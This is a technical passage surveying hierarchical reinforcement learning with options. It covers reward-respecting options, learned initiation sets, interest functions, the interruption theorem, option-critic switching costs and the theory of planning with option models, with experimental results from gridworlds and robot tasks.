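The size of the bonus controls how closely a reward-respecting option resembles an ordinary goal-reaching one. With a bonus weight of 100, the learned option took the shortest path through the penalized region. A one-step delay reduces a bonus of 1 by about 0.01 but a bonus of 100 by about 1, which equals the penalty for a step through the region. With a weight of 10, the option behaved in between, and planning was still faster than with the shortest-path option. With a weight of 0.1, planning was fastest at first but slower later.

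A second experiment used four rooms with unreliable movement, a region that penalized the agent, and one option for each of the four hallways. Sutton and colleagues compared four ways of creating options, again adding them to the primitive actions. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options. Eigenoptions, which are based on how movement spreads through the environment, came third. Options from option-critic, which learns them directly from the main task's reward, came last.

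Option-critic came last, which shows that using the environment's reward is not enough by itself. It learned its options poorly in states that the agent rarely visited. It also does not give its options separate stopping values, so it rarely learned four distinct, useful options.

Planning with primitive actions alone started slowly but ended slightly ahead of all the other methods. That final lead may not mean much, because the measure was the estimated value of the start state, and many estimates were higher than any policy could achieve. The clearer benefit of reward-respecting options was that they made planning faster.

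These results are good evidence that ignoring rewards can make an option less useful for planning, even when the planner has an accurate model of it. But both environments were small grids with a table entry for each cell, and a penalty was deliberately placed where a shortest path would cross it. In a maze where every step has the same penalty, the shortest path also has the smallest total penalty, so taking rewards into account would change much less.

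If the penalties move, the agent has to relearn its reward-respecting options, whereas a shortest path to the hallway does not change. Goal-conditioned values do not depend on the environment's reward, which is a weakness when planning for one task but useful when the tasks keep changing.

### Options that cover new goals

By contrast, each option in a finite set can have exactly the right stopping rule and account for the right rewards, but the set has no option for a goal that no one included.

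Options can cover new goals if the goals share a continuous parameter. In *Learning Parameterized Skills*, da Silva, Konidaris and Barto (2012) point out that an option is usually a single policy, whereas a footballer needs to kick with different forces towards different places. Their method learns policies for a few example tasks, then fits a function from the task's parameters to the policy's parameters. Given a new target, the function returns a complete policy.

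They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that throws darts at targets on the walls and ceiling of a room. The arm has three links but only one motor, and a throw is described by 37 numbers. For 60 random targets, they trained policies until each landed a dart within 5 centimetres of its target. As the target moved, the 37 numbers changed smoothly, except for a jump when the target was almost directly above the arm. Targets to the left and right required different kinds of throw, so the method first chose the kind and then interpolated between throws of that kind.

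After training on 24 targets, the arm missed new ones by an average of 30 centimetres on its first throw. The targets were spread over a total length of 10 metres. Learning a throw took an average of 22 policy updates from scratch, four when the agent started from a function fitted to nine examples, and about two when the function was fitted to 20 or more examples.

A UVFA provides the same kind of generalisation, but da Silva and colleagues objected to making the target part of the state, which goal-conditioned methods in effect do. They argued that learning would be slow and would require a more complicated function approximator. Schaul and colleagues later pointed out that the goal-conditioned approach has the advantage of learning off-policy without complete episodes for each goal, whereas the dart-throwing method needs a trained policy for each example target.

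A higher-level policy can use parameterised options like ordinary actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2015) gives the example of a learned skill for kicking a ball to position $\tau$, which becomes the action kick-to($\tau$). The policy chooses both the skill and the position.

The parameter can also affect when an option stops. In *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), one network takes an instruction such as "pick up X" and returns an action and a prediction of whether the task is finished. The instruction's parameters are categories rather than continuous quantities.

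*Practice Makes Perfect* (2024) keeps more of the original option definition. Each of its robot skills has an initiation set, a range of continuous parameters, a controller, a termination condition and a test for success. For a skill that places a ball on a table, the parameters specify where the gripper should be relative to the table. Because the termination condition and the success test are separate, a skill for reaching door D could stop at X and the attempt would be recorded as a failure. The planner would still need a model of how often that happens and its consequences.

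## Deciding where a long action may start and when it should stop

In the four-rooms environment, a designer wrote the starting and stopping rules for every hallway option. An agent that creates its own options has to learn these rules, usually while the options' policies are still changing.

Many methods let every option start anywhere, which means more computation for a planner. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) argues that selective initiation sets are worth learning because they reduce this computation. Selective sets can also keep the agent from starting an option where the option is likely to fail.

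### Skill chaining

In skill chaining, which George Konidaris and Andrew Barto introduced in 2009, the agent uses the initiation set of one option as the target of the next one it learns. It first learns an option that reaches the task's goal, and finds the states from which this option succeeds. Those states become the option's initiation set. The agent then learns a second option that only has to reach some state in that set, and continues in this way until an initiation set contains the start state.

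In the corridor of 101 cells, suppose the first option reliably reaches cell 100 from cells 80 to 99. The second option then only has to reach cell 80, and might succeed from cells 60 to 79. With five such options, the chain extends back to cell 0. *Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining* (Bagaria and Konidaris, 2020) combined the method with neural networks for tasks with many continuous state variables.

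The chain depends on accurate initiation sets. If an option's initiation set is too large, the previous option may end in a state from which this one fails. If the set is too small, the previous option has an unnecessarily hard target.

### Learning where an option succeeds

A straightforward way to learn an initiation set is to run the option many times and train a classifier, using states from successful runs as positive examples and states from failed runs as negative ones. *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2023) points out that this works for a fixed policy but goes wrong in three ways when the policy is still being learned.

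Old examples become misleading as the policy improves, because an untrained option fails from almost everywhere and those failures stay in the training data. The classifier's errors also tend to persist, and initiation sets mostly shrink, because the agent stops starting the option in any state the classifier excludes. The policy then gets little practice from that state, and the classifier gets no new evidence about it.

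The classifier also doesn't combine information from different runs that pass through the same state. Suppose one run goes from A through B and fails, while another goes from D through B and reaches the target. A appears only in a failed run, so the estimated chance of success from A is 0. But half the runs through B succeeded, and the agent got from A to B, so 0.5 is a better estimate for A.

Bagaria and colleagues replace the classifier with an initiation value function, which estimates the probability that the option's current policy will reach its target from a given state:

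$$\mathcal{V}_o(s) = \Pr(\text{option } o \text{ reaches its target} \mid \text{it starts in } s)$$

The probability that an option reaches its target from a given state is an ordinary value function, with a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching the target and no discounting. The agent learns it by temporal-difference updates, so the estimate for one state also informs the estimates for states that lead to it. The updates use old data to evaluate the current policy, so the estimates can rise as the policy improves. The initiation set contains every state whose estimate is above a threshold.

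In another version, the agent keeps the classifier but weights each success by $\mathcal{V}_o(s)$ and each failure by $1-\mathcal{V}_o(s)$. If the agent once failed from a state but now has an estimated success probability of 0.9 there, the old failure has a weight of 0.1.

To stop the sets from shrinking, Bagaria and colleagues add a bonus to the estimate before comparing it with the threshold. The bonus is larger in states where the estimate has recently changed, or where the agent has rarely started the option. The agent therefore keeps practising the option from some states where it does not yet expect to succeed.

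Both methods produced more accurate initiation sets than the plain classifier in tests on image-based versions of a four-room grid and the first screen of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The options also came to succeed from more states. The plain classifier became less accurate over time because its initiation sets stayed small while the policies improved.

A simulated robot arm then had to open a door, flip a lever or move a sliding mechanism, starting from one of 250 grasps. Most grasps worked for the door, so even random choice did well. For the lever and the slide, only the weighted classifier consistently led to success rates above 50%.

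Finally, they added their methods to deep skill chaining in a maze with a four-legged robot. The original version failed when its initiation sets depended on all 30 state variables, while both new versions solved the maze. The original had solved it in earlier work, but only with initiation sets based on the robot's position, so the new methods removed the need for a person to pick out the relevant variables. These last results come from only four or five training runs per method. The definition of success also requires an option to have a target, so it does not cover an option for running as fast as possible, for example.

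### Interest functions

An initiation set either allows an option in a state or rules it out, and such a sharp boundary is hard to learn by gradient methods. Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020), in *Options of Interest*, replace it with an interest function $I_o(s)$, which can take any value from zero upwards. The agent multiplies its usual probability of choosing each option by the interest and rescales the results to add up to 1:

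$$\mu_I(s,o) = \frac{I_o(s)\,\mu(s,o)}{\sum_{o'} I_{o'}(s)\,\mu(s,o')}$$

Suppose the agent would otherwise choose each of four options with probability 0.25. If their interests are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the new probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. An ordinary initiation set is the special case in which every interest is 0 or 1.

The agent learns the interests from the environment's reward, so no one has to define what it means for an option to succeed. When an option ends, the gradient raises the interest of options whose value in the current state is high compared with the alternatives.

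In the four rooms, Khetarpal and colleagues gave the agent a high-level policy that always chose uniformly among four options. With interest functions, the agent reached the goal in roughly 100 fewer steps, and the options specialised in different regions. The comparison gave interest functions an advantage, because only the agent with them could learn to choose one option over another. In later tests, the agents also learned their high-level policies, and interest functions still helped, particularly after the task changed. When a simulated cheetah had to run backwards instead of forwards, the agent with interest functions adapted best, although a standard method without options had done better on the original task.

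Interest functions save little computation unless some interests are exactly zero or the agent applies a cut-off. Khetarpal and colleagues illustrated the effect of a cut-off in a maze with 16 options. With fewer options available, the agent learned faster but ended with a worse policy.

### What changes if the agent uses V(s, g)?

A threshold on $V(s,g)$ could apparently replace a separate initiation set, but a suitable threshold depends on the pseudo-reward and the discount. Bagaria and colleagues report that this threshold was difficult to choose in an earlier method, Relay Networks. A success probability is easier to interpret, and it stays the same if a designer changes the reward used to train the policy.

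While the policy is improving, a threshold on $V(s,g)$ can exclude too many starting states or admit too many. Early in training, the values may be close to zero because information about the goal has not spread far, so the threshold excludes states from which the agent could already succeed. Later, Q-learning may give a state a high value because a good route exists, even though the option's policy cannot yet follow it.

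An initiation value function avoids this second error by evaluating the current policy, but its estimates will be out of date if the policy changes faster than the agent can evaluate it. Interest functions probably share some of the classifier's pessimism, because the agent rarely chooses an option with low interest, so that option gets little practice and its value may stay low.

Goal-conditioned learning helps here because the agent also learns about a goal while pursuing others, so it can still get new evidence about a state after an option excludes it as a starting point. Bagaria and colleagues used this in the maze, where one network estimated the probability of reaching any goal. An option could start wherever the estimated probability of reaching at least one state in its target region was above the threshold.

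### The interruption theorem

An option that starts in the right place may still run for too long. While it runs, the agent can compare the value of continuing with the value of choosing again. Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999 that switching when choosing again has the higher value never lowers the expected return.

Let $\mu$ be a policy over options, and suppose the agent knows its values for options that run to completion. The agent now changes only the stopping rule. It ends option $o$ in state $s$ whenever

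$$Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s)$$

It then chooses its next option with the same probabilities as before. According to the theorem, the new policy is at least as good as $\mu$ from every state, and strictly better from any state where the next option has some chance of being interrupted.

To see why, suppose the agent applies the new stopping rule to only one option and then goes back to $\mu$. The rule changes nothing unless it interrupts the option, in which case the agent gives up an expected return of $Q^\mu(s,o)$ for the larger $V^\mu(s)$. Using the rule once therefore cannot lower the expected return. The same argument applies to each later option, so using the rule every time cannot lower it either.

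Sutton and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a navigation task on a plane. Each primitive action moves the agent 0.01 in any direction, and the agent tries to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. There are seven landmarks, one of them at the goal. Each landmark has an option that takes the agent to it in a straight line from anywhere within a certain distance.

| Method | Steps to the goal |
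|---|---|
| Best policy that runs every option to completion | 600 |
| The same policy with interruption | 474 |
| Best policy with primitive actions | 425 |

Interruption lets the agent turn towards the next landmark early instead of having to touch each one on its route. This removes 126 of the 175 extra steps and needs no new planning, since the agent only compares values it has already computed.

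In a second example, the agent must move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at position 1, and another takes it to position 2 from anywhere beyond 0.5. Running both options to completion takes over 200 steps because the mass has to slow down almost completely halfway. With interruption, the task takes 121 steps.

Interruption also lets an agent respond to events. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions* (Sutton, Singh and colleagues, 1998), a simulated plane must observe as many sites as possible and return before it runs out of fuel. The weather at each site changes at random, and the plane earns a reward only if the sky is clear when it arrives. Each option flies the plane to a site or back to base. Planning over options reduced the problem from about 24 billion state–action pairs to 874,800 state–option pairs. Over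 100 simulated missions, the policy with interruption earned significantly more reward than the same policy without it. Both did better than a planner that searched for the best tour under the current weather and replanned whenever the weather changed.

An agent can even choose again at every step and always take the option with the highest value. An option may then last only one step, but Sutton and colleagues point out that long options may still have made the values much faster to compute. However, the theorem assumes that these values are correct and that switching carries no penalty.

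### Learning when to stop

Interruption improves the stopping rules of options the agent already has, whereas option-critic learns the options' policies and stopping rules from scratch, using only the environment's reward. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) let every option start anywhere, so a designer only has to choose the number of options.

The termination condition $\beta_o(s)$ is an adjustable function, often the output of a neural network. When the agent arrives in $s$, it computes the advantage of continuing:

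$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$$

A gradient step raises the stopping probability $\beta_o(s)$ when the advantage of continuing over choosing again is negative, and lowers it when the advantage is positive. For example, if continuing from $s$ is worth 0.6 and choosing again is worth 0.7, the step makes the option more likely to stop in $s$. This is a gradual version of the interruption rule.

Bacon and colleagues trained option-critic in the four rooms and moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. Option-critic recovered faster than two methods that used only primitive actions. When it learned four or eight options, they were more likely to stop near doorways, although no one had marked these as subgoals.

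But the options tend to get shorter. If the agent always chooses the best available option, $V(s)$ is the largest of the option values, so no option can have a positive advantage. The gradient can therefore raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Estimation errors make this worse, since an option that appears even slightly worse than the best one becomes more likely to stop. Bacon and colleagues expected this result, because primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP, so maximising return gives the agent no reason to prefer long options.

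An option may also run until the episode ends, because a single option's policy can solve the whole task. If that option has the highest value in every state, the agent has no reason to leave it, and the other options get little training.

### Charging for a switch

Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage in their video game experiments to keep options from shrinking. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, explain such a margin as a penalty for the computation needed to make a decision. An agent with limited computing power may prefer to keep a slightly worse option if that saves it the computation of choosing again. With a penalty of $\eta$ per switch, the termination gradient uses $A(s,o)+\eta$, so an option becomes more likely to stop only if continuing is worse by more than $\eta$.

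Longer options spread this cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at every step, the average cost per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\eta$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is $\eta$ for a one-step option ($\kappa=0$) and about $0.11\eta$ for an option with $\kappa=0.9$.

The right cost depends on the scale of the rewards. A cost of 0.01 may matter when the goal is worth 1, but will hardly matter when it is worth 10,000. If the cost is too high, the agent may keep running an option after a better one becomes available.

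Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, instead base the cost on how far the current option is ahead of its best alternative:

$$C(s,o) = \max\Big\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o' \neq o} Q(s,o')\Big\}$$

If the current option is worth 0.8 and the next best 0.6, the penalty for leaving the current option is the gap between them, 0.2. The penalty falls to zero if the alternative becomes better. A network learns to predict this gap. It cannot learn the penalty by maximising return, because the return would always be highest with no penalty.

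Ammoura and colleagues compared this method with a fixed cost and with a cost that penalises short options. After 5,000 training episodes in the four rooms, every method reached the goal every time, but the paths differed:

| Method | Steps to the goal | Average steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| Option-critic, no switching cost | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost of 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| Fixed cost of 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
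| Cost based on duration | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Cost based on the value gap | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The duration-based cost produced by far the longest options and the longest paths, so long options do not by themselves indicate success. The differences between no cost and the two fixed costs are small compared with the variation across the ten training runs.

In a second task, the agent steered a ball around obstacles, and the goal moved after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, the value-gap method succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the duration-based cost. Results again varied widely between runs, but all three methods eventually recovered in every run.

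### Did learned stopping rules help in the first place?

Option-critic often performs better with more options, but that alone does not show that long actions are useful. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) tested this in the four rooms by forcing every option to stop after one step. In a version with a penalty for each step, going from one option to eight cut the expected path from 963 steps to 117 with learned stopping and to 122 with forced stopping. The improvement therefore did not depend on options lasting longer than one step.

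Liu and Jing trace it to the policies inside the options, which became almost deterministic after very few updates, so they often settled on a wrong action and stopped exploring. A typical option was stuck in about 59% of states, however many options there were. But with eight options, all of them were stuck in the same state only 4% of the time. In the version with a reward only at the goal, adding random actions in the second half of training cut the path with one option from 307 steps to 55, about as good as eight options without the added random actions.

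With the same goal-only reward, learned stopping improved performance by 12% to 24% with two options but worsened it by 11% to 37% with eight. Liu and Jing also prove that a stopping rule trained only to maximise return can do much worse than stopping at every step. The rule may keep the current option running because that option has the highest estimated value, which prevents the high-level policy from trying an alternative whose value is still uncertain.

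The paper calls switching costs stopgaps because they hold back the drift towards one-step options without removing its cause. Its proofs do not cover objectives that include a switching cost, so they do not rule out a benefit from adding one. The experiments are strong evidence about option-critic in small grids, but weaker evidence about options learned for separate subgoals.

### When should an agent change its goal?

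Goal-conditioned agents usually follow simpler stopping rules. The most direct is to stop at the goal, which is enough only if the agent can reach it. Many manager-and-worker systems instead choose a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps. This limits the time lost on a bad subgoal, but the agent may have to keep going after it arrives or give up just before arriving.

A third rule is to choose a new subgoal at every step. According to Wibault and colleagues, this is the usual practice in hierarchical methods that learn to reach goals from recorded data. A high-level policy takes the state and final goal and picks a subgoal $\omega$, and a low-level policy takes the state and subgoal and picks an action:

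$$\omega \sim \pi_h(\cdot \mid s,g), \qquad a \sim \pi_l(\cdot \mid s,\omega)$$

After one action, the agent discards $\omega$ and repeats the process. The agent needs no termination condition, but it no longer commits to any subgoal. If the high-level policy always picks a state some distance ahead, the subgoal moves forward with the agent, so the agent may never reach a subgoal.

The hierarchy can still help because the low-level policy only has to find the first step towards a nearby subgoal. In the landmark task, long options helped in a different way, by reducing the computation needed for planning. In both cases, the agent can benefit from using long actions to decide what to do without carrying them out in full.

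### When does commitment help?

Committing to a long action can help before the agent has learned useful values. In the corridor, an agent moving at random found the reward much sooner when it kept each direction for ten steps. It would lose this benefit if it chose a new direction at random at every step.

A switching cost can also protect an agent from small errors in its values. Suppose an agent stands midway between two equally good goals, each ten steps away, and $\gamma=0.99$. It sets off to the left. After one step, the true values are about 0.914 for the left goal and 0.895 for the right. If the estimate for the left goal is too low by 0.03 in that cell, the agent turns back. If the estimates at the midpoint favour the left goal, it turns left again and could go back and forth until the estimates change. A switching cost of 0.02 would prevent this, because the right goal appears better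 by only about 0.01.

The computation needed to choose an option also affects how long an agent should stick with it. Choosing at every step takes little computation if the high-level policy needs only one pass through a small network. But if each choice requires a long search or many simulated trajectories, the agent may do better to commit to a decent option and use its computing time elsewhere.

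Committing to an option until it ends hurts performance when the agent has reliable values and can compare them with little computation, because the agent gives up the improvement that the interruption theorem guarantees. The loss is greatest when circumstances change, as with the weather over a site, or when an option's end point is out of the way, as with the landmarks. A time limit reduces the loss, but it ends good and bad options alike. A penalty for switching lets the agent leave whenever the apparent gain is large enough, but someone still has to choose the size of the penalty or a method for learning it.

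## Planning with models of options

Once an agent has models of its options, it can work out a plan without acting. The simplest method is value iteration with options in place of actions. The planner starts from any values $V_0$ and, on sweep $k$, computes for every state

$$V_k(s) = \max_{o} \Big[ r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p_\gamma(s' \mid s,o)\, V_{k-1}(s') \Big]$$

Here $r(s,o)$ is the expected discounted reward while option $o$ runs, $p_\gamma(s' \mid s,o)$ is the probability that $o$ ends in $s'$, discounted by how long $o$ takes, and the maximum is over the options that can start in $s$. The sweeps converge to $V^*_O$, the best values the agent can achieve with its options, even if some are semi-Markov. The agent then picks an option that attains the maximum in its current state, runs it until it terminates, and picks again.

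### Two runs in the four rooms

Sutton and colleagues ran this method in the four rooms with correct models of the eight hallway options. The discount factor was 0.9, and every starting value was 0 except the goal's, which was 1.

In the first experiment, the goal was in a hallway. With primitive actions, values spread by one cell per sweep, so most cells were still at zero after two sweeps. With only the hallway options, the first sweep gave accurate values to every cell in the two rooms beside the goal, and the second sweep covered the rest. The planner had an optimal policy after the second sweep, although later sweeps changed the values slightly.

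Each sweep also required less computation. In a typical cell, the planner compared two options with two possible end states each, so it computed four products. Planning with four primitive actions, each with four possible next cells, takes 16 products.

Sutton and colleagues then moved the goal to the middle of a room. Since hallway options alone cannot reliably reach such a goal, the planner also used the primitive actions, at 20 products per cell. For the first two sweeps, values spread from the goal one cell at a time. They then reached a hallway, and from the third sweep the hallway options spread them across whole rooms. By the fourth sweep, the values were close to correct everywhere. One corner cell first received the value of a detour through a hallway, and the next sweep replaced it with the value of a more direct route.

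Precup, Sutton and Singh report a similar run in *Planning with Closed-Loop Macro Actions*, where the goal was two steps from a hallway. After six sweeps, the planner had an optimal policy for every cell, whereas with primitive actions alone it would have computed values only for cells within six steps of the goal.

These are small problems with well-placed options. Sutton and colleagues point out that in a large problem, the planner may not have time for even one sweep over all the states. It then has to choose which states to update, and options do not remove that difficulty.

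### Why the plan achieves its planned value

If the option models are correct, an agent that follows the finished plan collects the planned value on average. Sutton and colleagues call this the value achievement property. It holds because the agent can do what the bracketed term in the update describes, running $o$ until it ends and continuing from wherever it stops. Once the values have converged, they satisfy the Bellman equation of the policy that picks the maximising options, and the only solution to that equation is the policy's true value.

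The planned value may still be lower than $V^*$, the best value possible with primitive actions. Precup and colleagues prove that a correct model never errs in the other direction:

$$r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p_\gamma(s' \mid s,o)\, V^*(s') \;\le\; V^*(s)$$

The left side is the return from running $o$ and then behaving optimally, and no behaviour can do better than $V^*$. A useless option with a correct model can therefore slow planning, but it cannot make the finished plan worse.

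They also prove that correct models remain correct when the planner chains them. The weight of reaching $s'$ by running option $a$ and then option $b$ is

$$\sum_{x} p_\gamma(x \mid s,a)\, p_\gamma(s' \mid x,b)$$

If option $a$ reaches a doorway with weight 0.6 and option $b$ goes from the doorway to a charger with weight 0.5, then running $a$ followed by $b$ reaches the charger with weight 0.3. The weights include the discounts, so multiplying them discounts correctly without the planner tracking time.

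Planning over merged states lacks this guarantee. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) gives an example of a region with two entrances, one 11 steps from the next region and the other 21 steps from it. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the correct weights are about 0.57 and 0.34. A planner that merges the region into one state has to use one number for both, as with the feudal manager's command to go south. The average, about 0.45, is right only if the agent uses both entrances equally often, which depends on the plan the planner has yet to make. If the plan always uses the far entrance, the agent gets less than the planner predicted. An option model avoids this problem because it has a separate entry for each starting state.

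However, the planner still has to store and update a value for every state. *Value Iteration with Options and State Aggregation* describes a compromise in which the planner first finds approximate solutions to subgoals over merged states, then uses them to solve the original problem exactly. This method was faster than ordinary value iteration on several problems.

### Where the speed-up comes from

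Let $e$ be the largest error in the current values, measured against $V^*_O$. During a sweep, the model multiplies each error by a weight $p_\gamma$, and the weights for one option add up to the average of $\gamma^{\text{duration}}$. If every option lasts at least $d$ steps, that sum is at most $\gamma^d$. Taking the maximum over options cannot enlarge the error, so after $k$ sweeps the error is at most

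$$\gamma^{dk}\, e_0$$

where $e_0$ is the error at the start. Cutting the error to 1% therefore takes about $\ln 0.01 / (d \ln \gamma)$ sweeps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 458 sweeps for primitive actions and 23 for options that last at least 20 steps.

*Approximate Value Iteration with Temporally Extended Actions* (Mann, Mannor and Precup, 2015) extends this analysis to problems with too many states for a table, where the planner samples some states and fits a function to the results. The paper defines $d$ as a minimum expected duration, which slightly overstates how fast the error shrinks. For example, an option that takes one step half the time and 39 steps otherwise lasts 20 steps on average. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it multiplies the error by 0.833 per sweep instead of $0.99^{20} = 0.818$, so the planner needs about 25 sweeps instead of 23.

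The argument relies on discounting. Saha and colleagues point out that the standard contraction property does not hold for agents that maximise their average reward per step, which makes convergence harder to analyse.

The bound also doesn't explain the result in the four rooms. From a cell beside a hallway, an option can end after one step, so $d$ is 1 and the bound is no better than for primitive actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 44 sweeps, but two were enough. Mann and colleagues offer a second explanation that fits this case better. An option connects distant states directly, so information about the goal doesn't have to pass through every state in between.

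### What breaks the bound

Adding the primitive actions to the set reduces $d$ to 1, which removes the guaranteed speed-up. Whether any speed-up remains depends on the starting values. The table uses the corridor of 101 cells with $\gamma = 0.99$ and an added option that walks ten cells to the right, stopping early if it reaches the goal. It gives the number of sweeps until cell 0 has its exact value.

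| Starting values | Primitive actions only | Ten-step option only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 (pessimistic) | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| All 1 (optimistic) | 99 | 10 | 99 |

With optimistic values, a single step right from cell 0 appears to be worth $0.99 \times 1$. The ten-step option leads to a cell with the same inflated value, but ten steps of discounting make it appear to be worth only 0.90. The planner takes the higher value, so it chooses the single step, and the inflated values fall by only 1% per sweep. With pessimistic values, the option is the first choice to connect a distant cell to the reward, so it has the higher value and the planner chooses it.

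*Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 1998) cites a proof that adding options to the primitive actions can never reduce the number of sweeps if the starting values are at or above the optimal ones everywhere. In the paper's own test, a maze with 121 cells and 11 rooms, adding options slowed planning when the starting values were optimistic and sped it up when they were pessimistic.

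Mann and colleagues show that a few long options can help even when most states have only primitive actions, as long as the values start too low. Suppose that some states have an optimal option of at least $d$ steps, and that from anywhere else the agent can reach such a state with at most $j$ near-optimal choices. If the values stay pessimistic, then over $k$ sweeps the exponent of $\gamma$ in their bound rises from about $k$ to about

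$$k + (d-1)\,\frac{k}{j+1}$$

With $d = 20$ and $j = 4$, 100 sweeps shrink the error as much as 480 sweeps with primitive actions would. If the long options are rarer, $j$ is larger and the gain is smaller.

### Results on larger problems

Mann and colleagues tested these predictions on three tasks. In the first, the planner decides when to replace a product as it wears out. They added one option, which keeps the product until it reaches a certain condition. With optimistic starting values, the option made almost no difference. With pessimistic ones, two sweeps with the option produced values similar to those from five sweeps without it. Even an option that replaced the product too early or too late helped somewhat.

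The second task was pinball, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. The state is the ball's position and velocity, so there are infinitely many states. The researchers placed 196 landmarks in a grid, plus one at the goal, and gave each landmark an option that steers the ball towards it from nearby. Planning with these options solved the task in about six sweeps, while planning with primitive actions took about 25.

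Each sweep also took less time with the options, because the planner needed 1,000 sampled states instead of 30,000. A version that stored values only at the landmarks was faster still. The comparison favours the options somewhat, because their policies came from a planner with a noise-free model of the same task. Performance fell sharply with fewer than 100 landmarks, so the method needs fairly dense coverage even in this small space.

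In the third task, the planner restocks a warehouse with eight products. The added options order nothing until the stock of one product falls below a set level. Again, the options sped up planning when the starting values were pessimistic but made little difference when they were optimistic.

### What options cost

The most basic cost is that a set of options can exclude the best behaviour. Hauskrecht and colleagues studied planning with only macro-actions, which are policies for a single room that end when the agent leaves it. To create one, they guess how much each exit is worth and compute the best policy for the room under that guess. If every room has a macro-action based on guesses within $\epsilon$ of the true values, and every macro-action lasts at least $\tau$ steps, the plan falls short of the optimal value by at most

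$$\frac{2\epsilon\gamma^{\tau}}{1-\gamma^{\tau}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 19.8 for $\tau = 1$ and 0.9 for $\tau = 20$. Longer macro-actions do better here because the agent makes fewer choices based on wrong guesses.

A designer who knows only the range of possible exit values can cover it with a grid of guesses. If the values lie between 0 and 1 and the guesses are 0.1 apart, a room with two exits needs about 100 macro-actions and a room with four needs about 10,000. Hauskrecht and colleagues used a smaller set in their experiments, with one macro-action for each exit and one for staying in the room.

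Extra options also make each sweep slower. In the 121-cell maze, a sweep took 0.045 seconds with primitive actions and 0.12 seconds with macro-actions added, so adding them saved time only if it cut the number of sweeps by more than 62%. A third version used only macro-actions and kept values only for cells on the borders between rooms, where macro-actions start and end. Each sweep took 0.019 seconds, and the resulting policies were nearly optimal.

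These times exclude the work of creating the macro-actions and their models, which can take longer than solving the original problem. That work may still be worthwhile if the agent faces many related tasks. Hauskrecht and colleagues tested this by moving the goal 25 times in each of three mazes. After each move, the planner used individual cells in the goal's room and macro-actions everywhere else.

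| Maze | Preparation (s) | Time per task, primitive actions (s) | Time per task, macro-actions (s) | Tasks needed to recover preparation | Average cost of the plan, primitive / macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 cells | 5.52 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 22 | 5.96 / 6.01 |
| 66 cells | 12.62 | 2.61 | 2.04 | 23 | 8.55 / 9.73 |
| 121 cells | 24.47 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 24 | 9.96 / 10.72 |

The number of tasks needed to recover the preparation time hardly grew with the size of the maze, which Hauskrecht and colleagues considered promising for large problems. But each task was only about 20% faster, and in the two larger mazes the plans performed 14% and 8% worse.

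### Options that make learning worse

A planner with correct models can ignore a bad option, but a learning agent can't rely on doing so. *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) studied when options help a learner and pointed out that adding them can make learning worse.

The corridor is an extreme example, where an agent that steps left or right at random takes 10,100 steps on average to find the reward. Suppose the agent gets a third option, which walks back to cell 0. If it chooses among the three at random, it will return to the start every third choice on average, and will need an average of more than $10^{42}$ choices to reach cell 100. A planner given the same option would only have to make one extra comparison per cell.

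Options also help less in some environments than in others. In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) found, in theory and in experiments, that for deterministic tasks with rare rewards, skills help less when the solutions are harder to compress. In the combination lock, for example, the correct sequence is random, so an option learned in one part of the lock is unlikely to help in another.

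### Choosing the best options is computationally hard

If a planner could use any option, choosing the best one for a single task would be trivial, because the optimal policy can itself be an option. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) therefore considers point options, each of which starts in one state and ends in one state. The paper proves that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of point options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of sweeps, and also NP-hard to find the set of $k$ point options that minimises the number of sweeps. Both results hold even when actions are deterministic.

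The proof uses set cover, the problem of deciding whether $k$ sets from a given collection together contain every element, which is known to be hard. Jinnai and colleagues turn this into a planning problem by making a state for every element and every set. An element's state leads to the state of each set that contains it, and from there the goal is two more steps away. Elements are therefore three steps from the goal, but the planner has only two sweeps. A point option from a set's state to the goal brings all that set's elements within two steps. So $k$ options are enough exactly when $k$ sets cover all the elements.

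Approximate solutions are also hard to find. For predictable environments, Jinnai and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose set of options is larger than the smallest possible by a factor of at most about $\log n$, where $n$ is the size of the problem. They prove that no efficient algorithm can do much better unless P equals NP. When outcomes are random, the limit on what an efficient algorithm can guarantee is far worse, and hardly better than using every candidate option. Adding the best option one at a time is also unreliable. In one six-state example, the best single option is not part of the best pair.

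In an 11 by 11 version of the four rooms, Jinnai and colleagues found the best sets of up to four options by trying every combination. These options started close to the doorways, and a standard heuristic that looks for such bottlenecks came close to the best possible planning time. The hardness results concern the worst case, so simple heuristics can still work well in environments with obvious structure.

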